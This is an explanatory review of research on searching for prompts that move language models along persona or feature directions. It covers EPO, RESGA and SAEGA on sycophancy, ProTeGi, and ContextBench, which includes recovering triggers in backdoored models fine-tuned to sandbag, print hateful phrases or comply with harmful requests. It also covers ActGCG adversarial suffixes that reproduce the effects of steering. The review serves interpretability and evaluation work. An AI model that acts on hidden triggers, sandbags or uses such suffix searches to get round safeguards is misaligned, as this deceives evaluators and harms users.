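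Saini and colleagues maximise this objective with EPO, which Thompson and colleagues designed to find prompts that strongly activate a chosen part of a model. The best fluency weight is hard to know in advance, so EPO runs searches for many weights side by side and lets them share their discoveries. The algorithm has five steps:

1. Start with a population of $M$ prompts of $n$ tokens each, and assign a different fluency weight to each of the $M$ places in the population.
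2. Make $r$ mutated copies of each prompt as GCG does, replacing one token per copy with a token from a gradient shortlist. The gradient here is that of the full objective, including the fluency penalty.
3. Run the model on all $M \times r$ copies and measure their true projection and cross-entropy.
4. For each fluency weight, keep the copy that scores highest under that weight. Any parent's copies can compete for any place, and one copy can fill several places.
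5. At regular intervals, restart. Choose a weight at random, keep the best prompt for that weight and discard the others.

With one prompt and a fluency weight of zero, this procedure becomes GCG. In their original experiments, Thompson and colleagues used eight prompts, 32 copies of each and 300 iterations, or 76,800 candidates per run. The eight fluency weights ranged from 0.1 to 10, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, and they restarted the search every 30 iterations.

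The search returns a set of prompts along a trade-off curve, known as a Pareto frontier. For each prompt on the frontier, the search has found no other prompt that is more fluent without scoring worse on the projection. The researcher can choose a prompt after seeing the whole curve.

The search uses restarts because it often gets stuck. For example, a word may consist of two tokens, and replacing either one alone produces nonsense, even if replacing both would give a better prompt. A search that replaces one token at a time would reject the first replacement and never try the second. A restart keeps only one prompt, which makes the frontier worse at first, but Thompson and colleagues found that within ten iterations the prompts were typically better at every point along the frontier.

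Even with restarts, the result depends heavily on the random starting prompts. Thompson and colleagues ran EPO 60 times on the same neuron of Pythia-12B, an open base model. The highest activation in each run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2, or from 0 to 8.6 among prompts with a cross-entropy below 5. An evaluator who runs the search once and finds nothing therefore has only weak evidence that no effective prompt exists.

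For the persona searches, Saini and colleagues used a population of 100 prompts, each eight tokens long, and ran 1,000 iterations, scoring candidates on batches of task questions. If each prompt had 32 mutated copies, as in the original experiments, a run would test 3.2 million candidates. Afterwards, they placed prompts from the frontier before validation questions, measured the change in the model's answers, and checked whether the effect was consistent across questions.

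The strongest prompts were often broken fragments or mixtures of several languages. One of RESGA's prompts for reducing sycophancy in Llama looks like half a sentence about a newspaper editor, and the one for Gemma mixes pieces of different scripts with stray punctuation. Neither mentions honesty or agreement. Saini and colleagues therefore measure fluency by how probable a prompt is to the model, not by whether a person can read it. They call the methods interpretable because the search target is a direction with a known meaning, but that doesn't explain why a particular string of tokens has its effect.

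Thompson and colleagues' experiments suggest that the conflict between strength and fluency is not specific to personas. For 50 random directions at each of seven layers, they compared EPO with a scan of 100 million tokens from the Pile. Without a limit on cross-entropy, EPO found prompts that aligned more closely with the directions than anything in the scan. When they considered only EPO prompts with a cross-entropy below 6, the scan did slightly better. EPO's advantage therefore came mostly from strings that people would be unlikely to write. EPO's prompts also aligned less closely at the middle layers, where researchers often take persona directions, than at earlier or later ones. *ContextBench* (2025) introduces variants of EPO intended to produce more fluent prompts.

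### Results on three traits

The sycophancy and myopic-reward tests use questions from a collection written by language models. Each question offers two choices, only one of which shows the behaviour, according to *Don't Lose Focus* (2026), which uses the same collection. In the sycophancy test, the user states an opinion, and the error rate is the share of answers that agree with it. The hallucination test counts wrong answers to multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions.

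The table compares the searched prompts against three alternatives: no intervention, a hand-written instruction such as "Answer honestly", and steering with a dense direction. All figures are percentage error rates, and the averages in the last row weight all nine tests equally.

| Test and model | No intervention | Manual prompt | Steering | RESGA | SAEGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy, Llama | 72.48 | 70.50 | 54.50 | 49.86 | 49.84 |
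| Sycophancy, Qwen | 86.00 | 72.00 | 79.00 | 50.63 | 49.95 |
| Sycophancy, Gemma | 82.00 | 80.00 | 80.00 | 62.65 | 70.70 |
| Hallucination, Llama | 51.45 | 50.72 | 50.72 | 45.12 | 46.95 |
| Hallucination, Qwen | 45.00 | 34.78 | 36.96 | 41.46 | 40.85 |
| Hallucination, Gemma | 57.97 | 55.07 | 57.25 | 51.22 | 49.14 |
| Myopic reward, Llama | 54.00 | 52.00 | 47.50 | 38.50 | 31.50 |
| Myopic reward, Qwen | 55.00 | 46.00 | 47.50 | 38.50 | 40.50 |
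| Myopic reward, Gemma | 58.00 | 38.00 | 51.50 | 34.50 | 38.50 |
| Average | 62.43 | 55.45 | 56.10 | 45.83 | 46.44 |

The paper's abstract reports that the searched prompts lowered the sycophancy rate from 79.24% to 49.90%. These figures are averages over Llama and Qwen only, and the second is SAEGA's. Gemma remained clearly sycophantic, at 62.65% with RESGA and 70.70% with SAEGA. With Gemma included, the average falls from 80.16% to 54.38% with RESGA and 56.83% with SAEGA. Both reductions are still larger than those from manual prompts or steering.

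The benefit on hallucination is much smaller. Averaged over the three models, the error rate was 45.93% for RESGA, 45.65% for SAEGA and 46.86% for the manual prompt. For Qwen, both the manual prompt and steering did better than either search method. The manual prompt also did slightly better than SAEGA on myopic reward for Gemma.

Differences of a few percentage points are hard to interpret with test sets this small. With 164 questions, sampling alone gives an error rate near 45% a standard error of about four points. The methods may also have answered different sets of questions, since most of the hallucination figures for RESGA and SAEGA correspond to whole numbers of errors out of 164, while most of those for the other methods correspond to whole numbers out of 138.

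Selecting prompts can add to this problem. Suppose a researcher tests 100 unrelated prompts on 164 questions, and every prompt has a true error rate of 50%. By chance alone, the best prompt would have a measured error rate of about 40%. If the same questions were used to choose a prompt and to report its performance, some of the smaller improvements could come from this selection effect. Measuring the chosen prompt on a fresh set of questions removes it.

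### ProTeGi and the value of the gradient

Saini and colleagues also compared their methods with GCG and ProTeGi, neither of which uses a persona direction. ProTeGi does not use numerical gradients, so it is the more informative comparison for judging whether access to the model's internals helps.

*Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search* (Pryzant, Iter and colleagues, 2023) presents ProTeGi, a method designed for people who can only send text to a model and read its replies. In the experiments, each round began by running the current prompt on 64 labelled examples and collecting the mistakes. For every four mistakes, a language model wrote four criticisms of the prompt, each describing a flaw that might have caused them. It then edited the prompt to address each criticism and wrote two paraphrases of every edited version.

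This produces more candidates than the researcher can test thoroughly. ProTeGi chooses among them with a bandit algorithm, which tries candidates on a few examples and uses most of the remaining tests on those that seem promising. The best four prompts go on to the next round. Six rounds of this improved on the starting prompts by an average of 15.3% across four classification tasks with GPT-3.5.

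Pryzant and colleagues call the criticisms "gradients" because, like a numerical gradient, they are supposed to indicate which way to change the prompt. *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (Melcer, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that such methods often improve performance, but that the gradient analogy does not accurately explain their behaviour. ProTeGi's success as a baseline therefore doesn't show that its criticisms of a prompt are correct.

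ProTeGi's error rate averaged 47.44% across the nine tests in Saini and colleagues' comparison, 1.6 percentage points above RESGA's (45.83%) and 1.0 above SAEGA's (46.44%). If each test had about 150 questions, the standard error of each gap would be around two points, or less if the methods answered the same questions. These figures do not establish that the persona gradient produces better prompts than ProTeGi's written criticism. ProTeGi also edits ordinary sentences, so its prompts are readable.

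The close result is also evidence that the persona direction is related to the model's answers. ProTeGi works from the model's mistakes on the task, whereas RESGA and SAEGA optimise an angle between activations and use the answers only to choose a final prompt. If the direction were unrelated to the answers, its gradient would not have usefully guided the search. However, unusual tokens could cause the same reduction simply by disrupting the model's answers, and the comparison with ProTeGi cannot rule this out.

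Saini and colleagues address these alternatives with two of their ablations, experiments that change one part of a method at a time. The first runs the same search with a random direction in place of the persona direction. This control is necessary because EPO can move activations along almost any direction, as Thompson and colleagues showed with random vectors, so a reduced projection proves only that the search worked. Any drop in sycophancy from prompts optimised for a random direction measures the effect of placing eight optimised but irrelevant tokens before the question. Prompts optimised for the persona direction must lower sycophancy by more than this to provide evidence that the direction matters.

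The second ablation keeps the persona direction but picks mutations at random instead of from the gradient's shortlist. This tests whether the gradient helps beyond trying many candidates and keeping the best. The ablation table also has a row for a search on the task loss, but the figures in that row repeat those for GCG, so it adds no independent comparison.

### What an error rate of 50% means

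Saini and colleagues interpret a sycophancy rate of 50% as neutralisation, meaning that the model no longer tends to agree or disagree with the user. But very different behaviours can produce the same rate on a two-choice test. Suppose option A is the sycophantic answer to 50 of 100 questions. A model that always answers A will give exactly 50 sycophantic answers, and one that answers at random will give about 50. A model that ignores the user's opinion and gives its own will also give about 50 if the users' opinions are evenly split, but it is the only one of the three that has become less sycophantic in a useful sense.

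Some of the discovered prompts may have worked by suggesting an answer letter to the model, although the paper does not test this. Both prompts that Saini and colleagues print for Llama on myopic reward contain a separate capital B, and in SAEGA's prompt it follows shortly after a fragment beginning with "Answer". SAEGA's error rate on that test, 31.50%, is the lowest in the comparison. If the two letters marked the myopic option equally often, always answering B would produce a 50% error rate, so suggesting the letter could not explain the result alone. If B marked that option in 31.5% of the questions, always answering B would produce the reported rate.

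*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) shows that a preference for one letter can easily look like reduced sycophancy. The researchers steered SmolLM3-3B, a small open model, along a sycophancy direction and recorded the difference between the log-probabilities of answers A and B. Steering at every token position, or only at those in the prompt, shifted this difference the same way on every question, regardless of which answer matched the user's biography. Measured sycophancy fell whether they added or subtracted the direction.

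If a model gives the sycophantic answer to all 100 questions in a balanced set, a strong push towards A changes the 50 B answers to A and lowers the sycophancy rate from 100% to 50%. A strong push towards B has the same effect on the rate. When the researchers steered only the assistant's turn, the push towards a letter disappeared. A small effect in the expected direction remained in SmolLM3-3B and Tülu 3 8B, but not in OLMo 3.

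This experiment used steering, while RESGA and SAEGA change the text of the prompt. It is still relevant because a searched prompt also acts through the prompt positions, and the researchers removed the letter effect only by not steering at those positions. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) found a related problem with vectors extracted from multiple-choice questions. Models were easier to steer towards the desired answer when it had a particular letter or position, and the favoured one varied between datasets. A direction that seems to represent a trait can therefore include a preference about the answer format.

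The sycophancy results themselves give some reason to suspect that the prompts disrupted the models' answers instead of making them neutral. For Llama and Qwen, all four error rates are within 0.7 percentage points of 50%. A model with no tendency to agree or disagree would come this close reliably only over thousands of questions, because its answers would vary by chance, but a model that always gave the same letter would have an error rate of 50% on a balanced set of any size. The objective also did not target neutrality, so a search that steadily reduced sycophancy could have gone past 50% and produced a contrarian model. The results are still compatible with real neutrality.

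### Evidence from inside the model

Saini and colleagues support their interpretation with several measurements of the model's internal state, the clearest of which is the number of active SAE features. The unmodified model had about 50 active features per token. Steering with a dense direction increased this to more than 150, RESGA increased it less, and SAEGA kept it between 50 and 60. SAEGA's prompts therefore did not push the model into the obviously abnormal state that steering caused. This is good evidence against a general breakdown, although a model in a normal state can still simply answer B.

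SAEGA also weakened features correlated with sycophancy and left unrelated ones mostly unchanged, while RESGA and steering had less consistent effects. This is partly by design, because SAEGA's direction consists of features chosen for their association with the trait. The result confirms that eight tokens can move those features together, but it is not independent evidence that the answers are more honest.

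Saini and colleagues also used the logit lens, which converts the activation at each layer into a provisional prediction of the next token. In the unmodified model, the difference between the two answers' scores grew through the layers and rose sharply near the end, which they attribute to accumulating sycophancy. With SAEGA, the difference stayed near zero in every layer. RESGA strongly suppressed the difference in the middle layers, which they interpret as overcorrection.

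A difference near zero is ambiguous. If it is an average over many questions, strong opinions on both sides could cancel out, as they should in a model that answers independently of the user. If it is near zero on each question, the model has almost no preference between the answers. The researchers favour something like the second reading. They report that SAEGA's projections onto the sycophancy axis form a narrow peak at zero, and describe the resulting behaviour as statistically indistinguishable from random choice. Such a model would not be flattering the user, but it would not be giving an honest opinion either, because an honest model should strongly prefer the correct answer when it knows it.

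When the researchers plotted the activations in two dimensions, SAEGA's formed a tight cluster, often displaced at right angles to the dense steering direction. They interpret this cluster as a region of honest behaviour. But the same eight tokens precede every question, so the cluster could also be tight because those tokens dominate the activation and the question affects it less than usual. Testing whether the model still answers factual questions correctly with the prompt in place would help to distinguish these explanations.

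Their remaining evidence concerns vocabulary shifts and perplexity, which is the exponential of cross-entropy. Vocabulary is informative because a prompt that only planted a letter would not be expected to change the model's other word choices consistently. A prompt with very high perplexity is far from anything in the training data, which makes a disrupted response more plausible. Neither measure replaces a test that swaps the two answer letters.

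There is better evidence that sycophancy directions can affect the content of an answer. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) tested directions for seven biases in five families of instruction-tuned models. For each bias, the researchers built the direction from all but one dataset and used it to recognise biased examples in the remaining one. The directions did better than random ones in all 116 tests. Their average score for each model was between 0.69 and 0.82, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

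They also took questions where a misleading cue had changed the model's answer, subtracted the directions from the activations, and measured how often the model returned to the correct answer. This test is more demanding than a sycophancy rate of 50% because the model must recover the correct answer on each question. Saini and colleagues could test their prompts the same way, using questions that the model answers correctly until the user states a wrong opinion.

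Open-ended questions avoid the problem of answer letters. *Don't Blame The Preferences* includes 20 of them, all ending in a request for agreement, and uses GPT-4.1-mini to rate each reply from 0 to 100 for sycophancy and for coherence. A prompt that only made the model favor a particular letter would have little effect on the sycophancy rating, and one that disrupted the model would lower the coherence rating.

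## ContextBench: finding readable prompts that activate a chosen feature

Many of the prompts that RESGA and SAEGA found were strings that no user would type. *ContextBench* tests whether a search can find prompts that are both effective and readable. The task, called context modification, is to rewrite part of a text in fluent language so that a chosen SAE feature activates or the model's behaviour changes. Robert Graham and five colleagues published the benchmark in June 2025 and later revised it for the ICLR 2026 conference. They also propose two extensions to EPO meant to make its prompts more fluent.

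### Why readability matters

The benchmark builds on *Eliciting Bad Contexts* (2025), in which Irving, Bloom and Korbak describe a model that behaves well in one context but would lie or sabotage code in a related one. An evaluator could confirm the problem by reading the model's output in the second context, but finding that context is hard. A model that is vulnerable to jailbreaks will produce bad output for some string however it usually behaves, so the evaluator wants bad contexts that are not jailbreaks. Irving and colleagues say that this distinction is hard to define. Requiring fluent text is a rough substitute. It excludes strings of random-looking tokens, but not the persona-based jailbreaks that Lu and colleagues used, which were ordinary sentences.

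Graham and colleagues argue that a fluent prompt is more likely to occur in real use, harder to detect and more informative about what triggers a behaviour. The first claim is the easiest to defend, because text that a language model predicts well resembles text that people write.

Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, found some evidence against the claim that fluent prompts are more informative. They ran GCG on SAE features of Gemma 2 2B with and without a fluency penalty. Three raters judged how clearly the resulting prompts showed what each of 60 features responds to, and the penalty made no significant difference. Activation strength mattered more, with a correlation of 0.645 with the ratings among prompts found without the penalty.

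### The tasks

In the first task, the search tries to activate each of 205 SAE features from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B as strongly as possible. The researchers chose features that differ in how often they are active, how many different words activate them, and whether the activation falls on one token or spreads across a passage. Some respond to a single punctuation mark, others to references to celebrities or to German text. The reported results cover only the 102 features from Gemma.

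In the second task, the search rewrites one sentence of a short story to change the word that the model predicts at the end. In one story, Max checks the weather forecast, packs extra water and climbs a steep trail. The model predicts that he will reach the summit "triumphant", and the search must make "injured" more likely. EPO succeeded with a sentence in which Max chooses unsuitable gear. The benchmark's 500 listed stories appear to be 100 handwritten stories with five target words each, and the main results use only the first target word.

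The third task uses ten models with backdoors, which were fine-tuned to misbehave when the prompt contains a trigger. The trigger may be a password, a system log suggesting that the model is being audited, or news from after a certain date. Depending on the model, the misbehaviour is giving wrong answers to science questions it could answer correctly (called sandbagging), printing a hateful phrase, or complying with harmful requests. The aim is to discover the trigger by searching for prompts that produce the misbehaviour.

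### Scoring strength and fluency

ContextBench scores each prompt separately for elicitation strength and fluency. For SAE features, strength is the feature's highest activation on any token of the prompt, divided by its highest activation among examples from a large text collection. For stories, strength is the change in the difference between the logits of the target word and the original word. Logits are the raw scores that a model turns into probabilities, and raising this difference by 1 multiplies the odds of the target word over the original one by about 2.7.

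ContextBench measures fluency by cross-entropy. It compares methods by the strongest prompt each one finds within a cross-entropy range of 3 to 9, which the researchers say matches human writing. The lower limit excludes text that repeats the same word, and the upper limit excludes gibberish. The upper limit is generous, since a cross-entropy of 9 corresponds to a typical probability of about 1 in 8,100 per token. Thompson and colleagues used a limit of 6, though for a different model and shorter prompts.

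To check that cross-entropy reflects readability, five people rated 80 sentences from 0 (incoherent) to 5 (perfectly natural). Their average ratings had a correlation of 0.94 with fluency as measured by cross-entropy. This strongly supports using cross-entropy to separate natural sentences from broken ones. The result is weaker evidence about small differences between fairly fluent sentences, because the sample covered the full range of ratings, which makes a high correlation easier to get. It also does not establish that every prompt with a cross-entropy below 9 is readable. Graham and colleagues add that cross-entropy favours generic or repetitive text and depends on which model calculates it.

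### Two ways to escape single-token edits

Both extensions address EPO's tendency to get stuck when it replaces one token at a time. In an invented example, the target is a feature for medical text, each word is one token, and the fluency weight is 1, so the score is the activation minus the cross-entropy:

| Sentence | Activation | Cross-entropy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| She parked the car | 0 | 4 | −4 |
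| She dressed the car | 1 | 7 | −6 |
| She parked the wound | 2 | 7 | −5 |
| She dressed the wound | 5 | 4 | 1 |

The last sentence has by far the highest score, but both routes to it from the first sentence go through one that scores lower than the first. Even searches that start from the same prompt can end with different results. When Cardoso and colleagues repeated GCG searches this way, the final activations typically spanned a range equal to 20% of the feature's strongest known activation.

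The extensions use a language model to change several tokens at once. Every 50 iterations, EPO-Assist gives GPT-4o the current candidates, ranked by activation when the target is an SAE feature. GPT-4o isn't given a description of the feature, so it has to infer the pattern from the candidates. It writes grammatical paraphrases of the best candidates and more varied sentences that test different guesses about what they have in common. The new sentences join the population, and EPO continues to edit them token by token.

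EPO-Inpainting uses LLaDA, a diffusion language model that was trained to restore tokens hidden anywhere in a text. Unlike most language models, which predict only the next token, LLaDA can fill gaps using the words on both sides. Every 15 iterations, the method keeps the 25% of tokens with the highest activation. It keeps each remaining token with a probability of 25%, to preserve some of the sentence's structure, and LLaDA refills the rest. In a 36-token prompt, the length used for SAE features, this keeps nine tokens for their activation and about seven at random, leaving about 20 for LLaDA to replace.

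EPO-Inpainting adds about 3% to the running time and EPO-Assist about 13%, because the calls to LLaDA and GPT-4o are infrequent. On the researchers' hardware, an EPO iteration took about 1.05 seconds, a call to LLaDA 0.55 seconds and a call to GPT-4o 6.8 seconds.

### Results on SAE features

The comparison also includes GPT-4o on its own. GPT-4o received an automatically written description of each feature and the text examples that most activate that feature, then wrote prompts without seeing how well they worked. The table covers only prompts within the fluency range.

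| Method | Mean strength | Features with a prompt in range | Features on which EPO-Inpainting was stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPO-Inpainting | 3.79 | 101 | – |
| EPO-Assist | 3.56 | 101 | 56.0% |
| EPO | 3.11 | 101 | 60.0% |
| GCG | 2.11 | 80 | 92.4% |
| Text examples | 0.85 | 99 | 96.9% |
| GPT-4o alone | 0.45 | 75 | 98.6% |

All three versions of EPO clearly beat GPT-4o and the text examples. The differences among the three are much less certain. The 95% confidence interval for EPO-Inpainting's win rate against EPO runs from 50.5% to 69.6%, so it barely excludes an even result. The intervals for EPO-Assist against EPO and EPO-Inpainting against EPO-Assist both include 50%.

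EPO can reveal inputs that a feature's text examples or description don't suggest. The text examples for one feature suggested that it responded to recent celebrities, but EPO found that famous people from the past activated it more strongly. Another feature had a misleading description, and the EPO methods discovered that it responded mostly to the number "1", while GPT-4o did not. GPT-4o might have done better if it could have tested its guesses. *SAGE* (2025) gives a language-model agent this kind of feedback, although the agent's goal is to explain a feature in words, not to find the strongest prompt.

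The ranking also depends on how the researchers measure activation. When they targeted the average activation over all tokens instead of the highest value on any one token, GCG beat EPO on 68.4% of features, EPO-Assist on 62.7% and EPO-Inpainting on 59.8%, still within the fluency range. The text examples and EPO-Inpainting each won on half of the features. EPO's advantage therefore seems to be in producing a strong response at one point in a prompt rather than sustaining it throughout.

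### Story edits and the "rash" example

GPT-4o did best on the stories, producing a larger change than EPO on 87.5% of them and than EPO-Assist on 83.3%. The researchers had told it the target word, so it could, for example, invent a reason for Max to end up injured without using a gradient. EPO-Assist beat EPO on 68.8% of stories even though the researchers did not give its GPT-4o component the target word. GCG produced no sentences in the fluency range.

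These win rates partly reflect how many sentences each method produced in the fluency range, since a method with more sentences has more chances to find a strong one. GPT-4o produced 2,639, EPO-Assist 1,597 and EPO only 374. The average EPO-Assist sentence was slightly weaker than the average EPO sentence, with an improvement of 1.65 compared with 1.80. The fluency limits also affect the win rates. Replacing GPT-4o with the smaller GPT-4o-mini inside EPO-Assist made the sentences more fluent but reduced their average effect. This version still won 60% of comparisons within the range because more of its sentences qualified.

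An edit can change the logits a lot without changing the story in the intended way. In one story, a young politician proposes a healthcare plan after working with policy researchers, and economic experts find it "sound". The target word was "rash", meaning hasty. EPO replaced the sentence about policy researchers with a nonsensical one that mentions shingles, fever and a headache. This made "rash" more likely because the word can also mean a skin condition. An evaluator looking only at the score would have concluded that the new sentence made the plan seem reckless.

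Graham and colleagues checked 20 stories for such shortcuts. The most common was inserting the target word into the sentence, which EPO and GCG each did in eight stories and EPO-Assist did in two. EPO relied on a second meaning in only one story. A filter can reject sentences that contain the target word. Thompson and colleagues used one in a similar task because their search otherwise tended to repeat the word. Detecting a change of meaning is harder because someone or something has to read the result.

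*JevOut* (2026), a later method for reversing a model's correct decisions, uses a language model to propose one additional sentence at a time. Each new context must pass an acceptance check, which can be used to reject unwanted shortcuts, before the target model scores it. The search needs only the target model's probabilities, not its gradients.

### Recovering planted triggers

The backdoor results were poor. ContextBench reports them only for EPO and GCG, based on 50 prompts from each, so it is unclear whether the two extensions would have helped. EPO recovered a one-token password in 5.1% of cases and GCG in 2.5%, a difference of only one or two prompts. Neither method recovered a password of two or three tokens. The model does not react until the whole password is present, so a search that finds the first token gets no signal to keep it.

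For the audit trigger, GPT-4o had to pick out one discovered prompt from a set that also contained three real triggers, and it succeeded every time. For the model that reacts to recent news, GPT-4o rated how closely the prompts resembled headlines from after July 2023. EPO's prompts averaged 1.1 out of 10, although some mentioned suitable subjects, such as the war in Ukraine.

EPO sometimes produced the target behaviour without the trigger. For example, it added a second question before the science question, which led the model to give the wrong answer. The score counted this as sandbagging, although the extra question may only have confused the model. Similarly, SAEGA's prompts may have lowered the myopic-reward rate by suggesting an answer letter.

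The search did much better when it targeted a direction in the model's activations. ContextBench found this direction by training a linear probe, a simple classifier, to separate activations with the audit trigger from those without it. EPO's prompts were then much closer to the real trigger and caused sandbagging in nearly 100% of cases. But training the probe required examples of the trigger, which an evaluator looking for an unknown backdoor would not have.

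### Applying the methods to personas

The benchmark has no persona-direction task, but its probe experiment comes close. That experiment suggests that a direction can guide a search to a behaviour when the model's output scores do not. A persona direction likewise gives a gradual signal, because a prompt can move an activation part of the way along it. It also requires less prior knowledge, because researchers can collect examples by instructing the model to show a trait, without knowing which other inputs bring it out. However, the search might only rediscover that kind of instruction. A request to be sarcastic is fluent and should score well on a sarcasm direction, but an evaluator would learn nothing new from it.

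EPO-Assist should be easy to adapt, because GPT-4o needs only a ranked list of prompts and the ranking could come from a projection. EPO-Inpainting is less suitable because it requires a measure of how much each token contributes to the score. ContextBench excluded it from the story task because a difference in logits cannot be divided among tokens. A projection at the prompt's last token, which Chen and colleagues use, has the same problem. Averaging the projection over all the prompt's tokens would solve it, but EPO did comparatively badly when the target was an average.

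A more basic difference is that the SAE task measures only how the model processes the prompt and doesn't examine its response. A feature for references to celebrities should be active when the model reads about a celebrity. But when a model reads a fluent description of a cruel character, its activations can project strongly onto a cruelty direction while it still answers as the default assistant. This would be the persona equivalent of the "rash" story.

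## ActGCG: whether a prompt can reproduce the effect of steering

A prompt can move a model's activations along a persona direction without changing how the model answers. Steering may also change a model's answers in a way that no prompt can. If so, a prompt search for that change would fail however long it ran, and anyone relying on a steering experiment would overestimate what users could get the model to do through a chat window.

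Akar uses ActGCG, a version of GCG, to test whether a prompt can reproduce the effect of steering. ActGCG searches for a suffix whose activations match those steering would produce. The work is an August 2026 bachelor's thesis from ETH Zürich, not a peer-reviewed paper. It covers two behaviours in small open models, with a few dozen prompts per experiment, so its figures are preliminary.

### Matching activations and matching behaviour

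A prompt can almost never reproduce a steered activation exactly, as Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*. A model with a fixed vocabulary and a limited context window accepts a finite number of prompts, which produce a finite number of points in a continuous space of activations. Steering moves an activation away from one of these points, and the result would land on another only by coincidence.

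The proof treats the squared distance between a steered activation and the activation from another prompt as a function of the model's parameters. This function is real-analytic, meaning that it equals its Taylor series around every point, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of parameters with probability zero. Mishra and colleagues rule out the first possibility by constructing parameters for which the distance is not zero. The result covers difference-of-means vectors. Even a vector chosen to force a match at one token position almost surely fails to match at the next.

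The theorem does not rule out close matches. A number drawn at random between 0 and 1 will almost surely not have exactly three decimal places, but it is always within 0.0005 of one that does. Mishra and colleagues leave open how close a prompt can come to a steered activation.

They also ran experiments on three models with between 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, using Chen and colleagues' "evil" persona vector and a vector for refusal. They used an algorithm that rebuilds a prompt from its activations, one token at a time. It recovered every prompt from the normal activations but failed at the first token on the steered ones. When the researchers chose the nearest token at each position anyway, they usually got the original prompt back, and the model answered it normally. The algorithm considers only prompts of the original length, so it could not have found one with a suffix added.

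Another test used prompts containing up to 64 examples of a steered behaviour. With many examples, the model began to behave as it did under steering, but its activations moved further from those produced by steering. A prompt can therefore produce similar behaviour without matching the activations. An evaluator studying personas cares mainly about behaviour, so this mismatch does not settle whether a prompt can reproduce the effect of steering.

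### The matching objective

ActGCG first needs target activations. Akar builds a difference-of-means vector at each of four layers (10, 14, 18 and 22 of the 26 in Gemma 2 2B). He then runs the plain prompt through the model, adds the vectors at the "filler" positions with strength $\alpha$, and records the resulting activations. The filler tokens are the chat-template tokens between the user's message and the model's reply. They are the same for every prompt, whereas reply tokens vary from run to run.

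The search then looks for a suffix that minimises the squared difference from this target:

$$\mathcal{L}(s)=\sum_{\ell}\sum_{p}\lVert\mathbf{a}_{\ell,p}(x\,\Vert\,s)-\mathbf{t}_{\ell,p}\rVert^2$$

Here $\mathbf{a}_{\ell,p}(x\,\Vert\,s)$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ and filler position $p$ when suffix $s$ follows prompt $x$, and $\mathbf{t}_{\ell,p}$ is the target activation at the same layer and position. The rest of the method is ordinary GCG, with a 20-token suffix and 250 steps. When the model answers, it receives the suffix but no steering.

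This loss has a natural stopping point, because it is zero when the activations equal the target. Saini and colleagues instead search for prompts that steer as far as possible, and an ordinary projection has no upper limit. The sarcasm example from the first section shows the difference. Steering moved the activation from (2, 1) to (3.5, 3), which has a projection of 4.5. Suppose three suffixes produce these activations:

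| Suffix | Activation | Projection | Squared difference from target |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 3) | 4.2 | 0.25 |
| B | (8, 6) | 9.6 | 29.25 |
| C | (−0.5, 6) | 4.5 | 25 |

A search that maximises the projection would choose B, which overshoots the target. C has exactly the right projection but differs from the target in a way the projection does not measure. Minimising the matching loss selects A.

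The disadvantage is that the matching loss penalises every difference from the target, including those unrelated to the behaviour. Some of the activation changes caused by adding a suffix may be harmless, but the search still has to minimise them.

### Answering in German

The main experiments test whether a suffix can make a model answer English prompts in German. Akar built the steering vectors by contrasting German questions and answers with their English versions, then optimised a separate suffix for each of 30 test prompts. An answer counted as a success if a language detector classified it as German and it did not consist only of repeated phrases.

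At a strength of 2, the suffixes succeeded on 86.7% of prompts for Gemma 2 2B, 96.7% for both Qwen3 1.7B and Qwen3 4B, and 100% for Llama 3.2 3B. Each prompt accounts for 3.3 percentage points, so the differences between models are small. Akar also tried eight other strengths from 0.4 to 5 on Gemma and Qwen3 1.7B, and 2 worked best. At a strength of 1, the success rate was 53.3% for Gemma and 80.0% for Qwen3 1.7B.

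For comparison, Akar steered Gemma at the filler positions without a suffix. Gemma answered in German on 27 of the 30 prompts with steering and on 26 with the suffixes, so in this case text reproduced almost all of the effect of steering.

Suffix length had a modest effect. On Gemma, Akar tested lengths from five to 50 tokens, with five random seeds for each. Longer suffixes sometimes did better, but the gain beyond 20 tokens was small and the search took longer. Position mattered more than length. At the same strength, a prefix reached only 60.0%, and this fell to 33.3% when the search also tried to match the steered activations on the prompt's own tokens.

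The choice of loss also made a large difference. Standard GCG, with a German opening phrase as its target string, succeeded on 36.7% of prompts for Gemma and 83.3% for Qwen3 1.7B. Akar tried only one such phrase, and another might have worked better. SSR, an earlier method, optimizes the prompt toward a set cosine similarity between the activation and the steering vector. It succeeded on 40.0% of prompts for Gemma using only the last prompt token and 53.3% using the filler positions, so most of its gap with ActGCG remained when both methods used the same positions.

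Akar also tested the reverse, whether steering can reproduce the effect of a prompt. He measured how each Gemma suffix changed the activations at the filler positions, then added that change to the model's activations without the suffix. Each prompt's own vector produced German 50.0% of the time at a strength of 1 and 63.3% at a strength of 2. A single vector averaged over all 30 prompts did better, at 66.7% and 80.0%, probably because averaging removes changes specific to one suffix or prompt. These rates are still below the suffixes' own 86.7%, perhaps because a suffix remains in the context, where every later token can attend to it.

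### One suffix for many prompts

A suffix optimised for one prompt may exploit some peculiarity of that prompt. Akar therefore trained a single suffix on 20 prompts by adding up their losses, then tested it on 30 new prompts. Akar also tested it on related models, using the 20 training prompts. The table gives the percentage of answers in German.

| Suffix trained on | Training prompts | New prompts | Similar or smaller model | Larger model |
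|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 90.0 | 73.3 | 65.0 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 95.0 | 80.0 | 95.0 | 60.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 95.0 | 96.7 | 95.0 | – |

The suffixes generalised well to new prompts but did not transfer reliably to larger models. Gemma's suffix almost never worked on Gemma 2 9B. Each transfer was between models of the same family, which is an easier test than transfer to an unrelated model.

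The suffixes were also mostly unreadable, so Akar had another language model rewrite the suffix as coherent text halfway through the search, then continued ActGCG for another 125 steps. With GPT-5.5 as the rewriter, Gemma's success on new prompts rose from 73.3% to 96.7%, and the suffix worked on all 30 prompts with Gemma 2 9B. Rewriting only at the end gave 70.0% with GPT-5.5 and 0% with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B.

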